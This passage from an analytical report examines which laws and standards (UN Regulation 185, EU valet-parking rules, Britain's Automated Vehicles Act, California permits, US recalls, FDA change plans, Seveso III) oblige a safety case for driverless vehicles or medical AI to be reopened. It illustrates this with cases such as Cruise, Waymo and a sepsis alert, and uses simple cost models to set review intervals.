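These evaluators can supply evidence and say publicly that an argument is weak, but the developer still decides. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits when it stopped trusting the company's account, whereas METR had no permit it could suspend.

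## Laws and standards on when a safety case must be reopened

AI developers can mostly decide for themselves when to re-examine a safety argument. A company that runs driverless cars has less freedom, because a public authority has usually approved the cars or can order them off the road. Four kinds of event can oblige such a company to act, and the delivery robot could run into all of them:

- a change to the system, such as new detection software
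- a change to the environment, such as the council's decision on scooters
- an incident, such as a collision with a pedestrian
- a fixed date, such as a year since the last review

Rules on driverless vehicles cover new software and crashes at length, but contain much less about streets that change while the vehicle stays the same, which is how the robot's safety case failed.

### A United Nations regulation that is not yet in force

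Connected Automated Driving reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for its regulation on driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation (draft No. 185) counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

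The regulation will bind the countries that apply it, probably including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. These countries recognise one another's approvals. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls global technical regulations non-binding templates that each country can choose to turn into law.

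Both texts give manufacturers the same three duties. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning its own processes for finding and controlling risks. Auditors must check these processes, which have to cover the driving system's whole life (UN News, 2026). The manufacturer must also have a safety case showing that the car drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". After release, it must monitor its cars and report what happens. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters rely on these duties more than on pass-fail tests.

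The clearest triggers are the incidents and dates in the reporting rules. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft global text: "timely notification of critical occurrences", short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends.

How serious an incident has to be is disputed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objects that a "medical attention" threshold could include somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor sensor fault could meet a "tow away" threshold. These are fair complaints about wasted effort, but thresholds based on injury and damage also miss incidents such as the one in Austin, where Waymo's cars passed the school buses without touching anyone.

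### From a report to a reopened case

A manufacturer can file a report and leave its safety case unchanged. In May 2026, experts working on the official guidance considered a passage under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence, but the conclusions would "not necessarily result in the identification of a corrective action", according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). That is sensible because many incidents are somebody else's fault, but it leaves the manufacturer to decide whether an incident has contradicted a claim in its safety case.

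The European Commission's October 2026 proposals for the regulation's next phase, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include "explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and approval review". The current text probably leaves this link loose, since the Commission is proposing to make it explicit. The Commission also proposes leading safety performance indicators and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Britain has suggested possible requirements for what a car does when the remote support it expects does not arrive. San Francisco's power cut would have tested both the recovery plan and the British requirements, but neither is law.

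Some existing provisions would have applied to earlier accidents. The draft global text, as quoted by the Alliance, calls for the car "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. If the Cruise car had followed this rule, it would not have dragged anyone. The Alliance replies that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States.

Another provision requires the car to comply with the traffic rules wherever it operates, so a changed environment can matter even though the provision doesn't mention it. If a city changes its rules, a car that used to comply may break them with the same software. The Alliance accepts that a safety management system should collect updated traffic rules, which for the delivery company would have meant reading the council's agenda. However, it calls this an ongoing operational task rather than something to verify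 in a design.

Traffic rules are only part of what can change on a street. An April 2026 proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would add traffic density and "dynamic element types" to the safety case guidance, where the earlier wording was "no new behaviours or traffic flows". A scooter on a pavement would be a new type of moving element, so the proposal is at least aimed at the right problem.

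### Planned changes in European car parks

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, from August 2022, sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Its preamble calls for a safety management system and for manufacturers to report in-use data to the authorities that approve vehicles. Manufacturers could at first register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under a small-series scheme.

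The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules on 3 March 2026, and the amendment took effect later that month. It lifts the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. In return, manufacturers must meet extra requirements. One is that the operating manual must contain a process for a changing operational design domain (ODD), "to ensure the assessment of the planned changes".

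This is one of the few provisions that name a change in the operating conditions as a trigger. It suits a car park, because whoever runs the building decides when to move a ramp or repaint the bays and can tell the manufacturer first. It would suit a street poorly, because it covers only planned changes. The council planned to admit scooters, but the delivery company didn't, and nobody plans a change such as more people carrying umbrellas in August.

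The amendment also requires tests with the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies. The tester places it in front of the car, behind a curve, and at the top and bottom of ramps. If the manufacturer picks an object the size of a five-year-old, the test does not cover a crawling baby, and it would not have to be repeated just because smaller children or animals began to appear in the car park.

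### Britain's test of safe and legal driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and the government has been aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the transport secretary authorises vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally", and can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle no longer meets that test.

In principle, this test covers a changed environment well, because whether a car can drive safely depends on the road as much as on the car. A car could stop meeting the test without any change to its software, but someone would still have to notice. Under the Act, the transport secretary must monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and inspectors will be able to investigate incidents.

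Much of the detail will come from a statement of safety principles, which the government must base on the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government put a draft out for consultation in June (*Automated vehicles statement of safety principles*, 2026). When it asked earlier what the principles should cover, some respondents wanted them to extend beyond approval. The *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses and next steps* lists their examples, which all concern changes to the vehicle rather than the road: software updates, recalls, and "re-authorisation after major changes".

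TRL's *In-use monitoring of AVs*, a British research report with no legal force, proposes an arrangement closer to the outer loop of Burton and Herd. A regulator would set minimum requirements for monitoring, and the manufacturer would have to show in its safety case how it meets them. The manufacturer would therefore have to explain, when applying for permission to deploy, how it would find out if it was wrong.

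### Permits in California and recalls across the United States

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend an autonomous vehicle permit if it decides, based on the vehicles' performance, that they are "not safe for the public's operation". It cited this ground, along with misrepresentation, against Cruise in October 2023. The ground could cover almost anything, including a change on the roads, but in practice the DMV needs evidence of poor performance to use it.

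A company also needs the DMV's approval to expand its ODD, for example to new areas. If the city changes within the approved area, the company has nothing to apply for. Such a permit system therefore leads to much closer review of a robotaxi's move to new streets than of changes to the area where it already drives.

The DMV proposed in 2025 to require a safety case from applicants and to give itself more limited sanctions, such as restricting where or how fast a fleet may drive. Limited sanctions make it easier to act early, because an official who can only ground a whole fleet will want strong evidence first. Keeping Waymo off the freeways in November 2026, for example, left its service running on other streets.

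Federal law has no equivalent permit. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the federal regulator, steps in afterwards. The main trigger is a safety-related defect, which the manufacturer must report "not more than 5 working days" after determining that it exists. The manufacturer must then notify owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA also holds that the duty begins when the manufacturer should have determined that the defect exists, which limits the benefit of delaying that decision.

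The law recognizes defects in a vehicle's performance as well as in its parts, so recalls have covered software that let vehicles drive into floods and roadworks. But a recall fixes one defect and does not oblige the company to check which other claims in the safety case relied on the same reasoning. Waymo's school-bus recall did not address the wrong answer given by a remote assistant.

NHTSA also has a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. In 2026 it proposed to extend and modify the order, according to the title of a Consumer Reports comment. In its earlier comments on the UN draft, Consumer Reports asked for each report to show whether the car was outside its operational design domain and whether it had used remote assistance. It also asked for the number of miles driven. These additions would take little effort and would help an outsider tell which part of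 a safety case a crash had put in doubt.

The United States has not yet decided what to do with the global UN text. Under the process in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that finds it cannot adopt such a text must explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and behaviour after a crash. GlobalAutoRegs gives 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments.

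### What the standards add

Engineering standards describe how to keep a safety case up to date in more detail than these laws do. Following them is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

| Standard | Status | Main relevance after release |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Keep the safety case current through field data and safety performance indicators |
| ISO 21448 | 2022, under revision | Watch for hazards that nobody knew about at release, evaluate them and respond |
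| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design, verification and validation of automated driving, and so the evidence that a later review would re-examine |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles, including measures during operation |

UL 4600 comes closest to a general duty to reopen, because its indicators can reveal a change on the street before anyone is hurt. But the company chooses the indicators and their thresholds, and an assessor can only judge whether the choice was reasonable. Under ISO 21448, engineers would look for new triggering conditions, which is the right response to the scooter problem. ISO/PAS 8800 matters because training and test images can go out of date even when the software hasn't changed.

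### Safety outside the boundary

York's SACE guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, deals with a changed environment through its claim that a system stays safe outside its defined operating context. The claim covers both planned cases, such as a person taking over the controls, and unplanned ones. Version 1.1, published on 27 July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

A whole stage of the guidance deals with this claim. Applied to the delivery robot, whose domain excludes ice, the steps would be roughly these:

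- Assess what could happen if the robot ends up on ice anyway.
- Show that it recognises the edge of its domain, for example by noticing that a wheel has begun to slip.
- Show that it can cross that edge safely in both directions. It should not brake so hard that it slides, or speed up again on the first dry paving stone.
- Choose a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible outside the domain, such as creeping to the inner side of the pavement and stopping there, and check that this really is the safer choice.
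- Demonstrate that the robot carries out the strategy.

Checking the strategy is important because a manoeuvre can be safe in most situations and terrible in one, as pulling over was for Cruise.

This method protects people in the first minutes after something goes wrong, before any committee could meet. It works for scooters only if the developers included their assumption about traffic speed in the definition of the domain. If the domain is defined as "town-centre pavements in daylight", a pavement full of scooters is still inside it, so the robot can't detect that it should stop. If the definition excludes traffic faster than 11 km/h, the first scooter takes the robot outside its domain and it can stop. Writing assumptions into the domain's definition is therefore worth the effort.

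SACE leaves operational safety management out of scope. A developer could therefore follow every step and still have no process for learning that the top-level claim, that the system is safe "throughout its entire operational life", had become false. SACE needs to be used with a standard such as UL 4600.

### Changes approved in advance

American medical regulators have dealt with one part of this problem more neatly than vehicle regulators. Makers of medical software used to have to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review each significant change to a product. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the product. The maker can then make any change "consistent with" the plan without a new application.

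The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 on products that use AI divides a plan into three parts. A description lists the intended changes. A protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and install it. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and how they affect one another. If a new version fails the protocol's tests, the maker may not install it under the plan.

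Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays, and it wants to add images from more hospitals every six months. The FDA can review the update method once, including the score that each new version must reach. Each new version then needs a round of testing instead of a new application. If the company wants the software to find tumours too, it has to apply again.

The FDA's approach resembles the adaptive water heater, which could choose only among settings its engineers had already reviewed. However, the FDA reviews a method for producing new versions and can't inspect each one beforehand. The UN regulation seems stricter about systems that adapt on their own. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, lists a prohibition on self-modifying systems.

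A plan of this kind specifies only which changes to the product need a new review, and it covers only changes that the developers foresee and make themselves.

### A sepsis alert in a pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because its patients had changed. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment, and the hospital used software from the records company Epic to score patients and alert staff to those at risk. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and weakened the usual link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the software was raising spurious alerts.

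Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at 24 American hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. After the pandemic arrived, the daily number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The alerts per patient therefore multiplied by:

1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2

The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. These figures don't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, and some patients with severe Covid-19 did develop sepsis. But nurses have limited time, and daily alerts for about a fifth of all patients do little to help them decide whom to see first.

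A predetermined change control plan might have sped up a repair of Epic's software in the autumn of 2020, but it would not have prompted anyone to switch the alerts off that spring. The software had no such plan, and the law allowing them was more than two years away. Even if a plan had approved retraining on recent patients, in April 2020 the company would have had only a few weeks of data on a new disease, often without a settled diagnosis. If the protocol tested each new version on patients from 2018 and 2019, a retrained model could have passed while still failing on the wards.

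A simple monitor could have done so. If the hospital had decided beforehand to hold a review whenever the daily alert rate exceeded, say, 15%, the rise to 21% would have triggered one whatever its cause. Michigan managed without such a threshold because its staff noticed the change and a committee had the power to act. But the change was very conspicuous, and a slow drift in the mix of patients might have gone unnoticed for years.

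The pandemic may have exposed weaknesses the safety case already had, as well as creating new ones. In another study, published in 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the same software on about 38,000 stays at the Michigan hospital from before Covid-19. At the alert threshold, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The hospital could have found this out in 2019, but a rule that reopens a safety case only after a change would have kept this one closed.

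### The trigger that the rules cover least

Changes to a system are the easiest trigger to write into law, because the company makes them, knows their date and can delay them until someone approves them. Incidents are also fairly easy, because they involve injured people and damaged cars. No one is obviously responsible for a change in the environment, and it may have no clear date. For example, scooter traffic on a pavement can grow from two a month to two an hour without anyone deciding that it should.

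Reviews on fixed dates are the usual way to catch changes that nobody notices, but the rules for vehicles make little use of them. The UN system includes periodic reports, but reporting on trends doesn't require anyone to recheck the safety case's assumptions. The Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify how often auditors will examine a manufacturer's safety management.

European law on chemical plants covers all four kinds of trigger in one rule. Under the Seveso III Directive of 2012, the operator of a high-risk plant must review its safety report at least every five years, after a major accident, and before modifying the plant in ways that matter for safety. It must also do so at any other time when "new facts" or new technical knowledge justify it. "New facts" is vague, but it would include a school built next to the plant. Driverless cars encounter new facts far more often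 than most refineries do, so a similar clause for vehicles would need a shorter review interval and some indication of which facts count.

### What a review costs

The car industry's main fear is that frequent reviews would slow improvements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that heavy documentation can "freeze specifications" and hold back updates, and it doesn't want "full recertification for incremental adjustments" to an ODD. Some invented figures show when this objection is right.

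Suppose an update would prevent two injuries a year across a fleet, and a review would delay it by three months. The delay costs half an injury on average. There is also a 5% chance that the update contains a new fault, which would cause injuries at a rate of ten a year and take three months to discover, so 2.5 injuries in all. If the review catches 80% of such faults, it prevents:

0.05 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.1 injuries

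The review does more harm than good here. The harm and good would be equal only if the chance of a fault were 25%. For a small, well-tested fix, a quick check of the affected claims would be better, which is the argument for approving some changes in advance.

The same reasoning doesn't justify leaving a safety case closed when the street has changed. No improvement has to wait for that review, because the company can keep installing fixes while it re-examines its assumption about joggers. A law that requires review only when software changes also creates a bad incentive, since a company can avoid review by not updating its detector for scooters.

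How often should a review take place if nothing seems to have happened? Let c be the cost of a review and T the time between reviews in years. Assumptions fail unnoticed λ times a year on average, and each year spent with a failed assumption causes expected harm h. A failure goes undiscovered for half an interval on average, so if failures are rare the yearly cost is about:

c / T + λ × h × T / 2

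This is lowest when:

T = √(2c / (λh))

If a review costs £200,000, there is one unnoticed failure every two years, and the harm is worth £1.6 million a year, the best interval between reviews is about eight and a half months. If monitors catch three quarters of the failures as they happen, λ falls to a quarter and the best interval doubles. The savings from fewer routine reviews therefore cover part of the cost of good monitoring. Nobody knows λ or h with any precision, but the best interval varies with the inverse square root of each, so an estimate of the harm that is four times too high only halves the interval.

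The risk of lawsuits may also discourage people from recording doubts about safety. The Alliance points out that American courts give claimants wide access to a company's documents, and it wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions. An engineer who writes "we are no longer sure about this assumption" may be creating evidence for a later lawsuit. Some protection could make people more candid, but too much would let a company record a doubt, ignore it and withhold the record from the person it injured.

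### Who decides

| Regime | What starts a review or restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | "Critical occurrences", through reports | The manufacturer at first, then the authority that approved the car |
| EU rules on valet parking | "Planned changes" to the ODD | The manufacturer, through an assessment process in the operating manual |
| Britain, not yet fully in force | A vehicle that no longer drives "safely and legally" | The transport secretary |
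| California | Vehicles "not safe for the public's operation" | The DMV |
| US recalls | A safety-related defect | The manufacturer, or NHTSA if it orders a recall |
| FDA change plans | A change not "consistent with" the plan | The FDA |

In most of these regimes the manufacturer makes the early decisions because it has the data. That is hard to avoid, but the manufacturer also has the most to lose from a restriction. Consumer Reports wants independent checks so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance answers that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases to the depth set out in the UN text. If that is true, authorities will struggle to review a case again every time a city changes, so they should concentrate on checking how companies detect such changes.

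Under mutual recognition, an approval authority in one country may have to judge whether a change in another has undermined a safety case, while the officials who can see the change need no particular expertise in safety cases. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when Switzerland asked whether the UN rules on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval, Britain's representative said they would apply only to those that grant one.

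Local officials are closer still but usually have the least power. Austin's school district had the best record of Waymo's violations but could only ask the company to stop. In a December 2024 survey cited by Consumer Reports, 52% of American adults wanted local governments to keep their say over whether and how driverless cars use their roads, and 21% did not. Giving every town a veto would make a regional service almost impossible to run, but a narrower right would provide much of the benefit. A town or school district could file a documented change or incident, and the company would have to reply by a set date, listing the claims it had re-examined.
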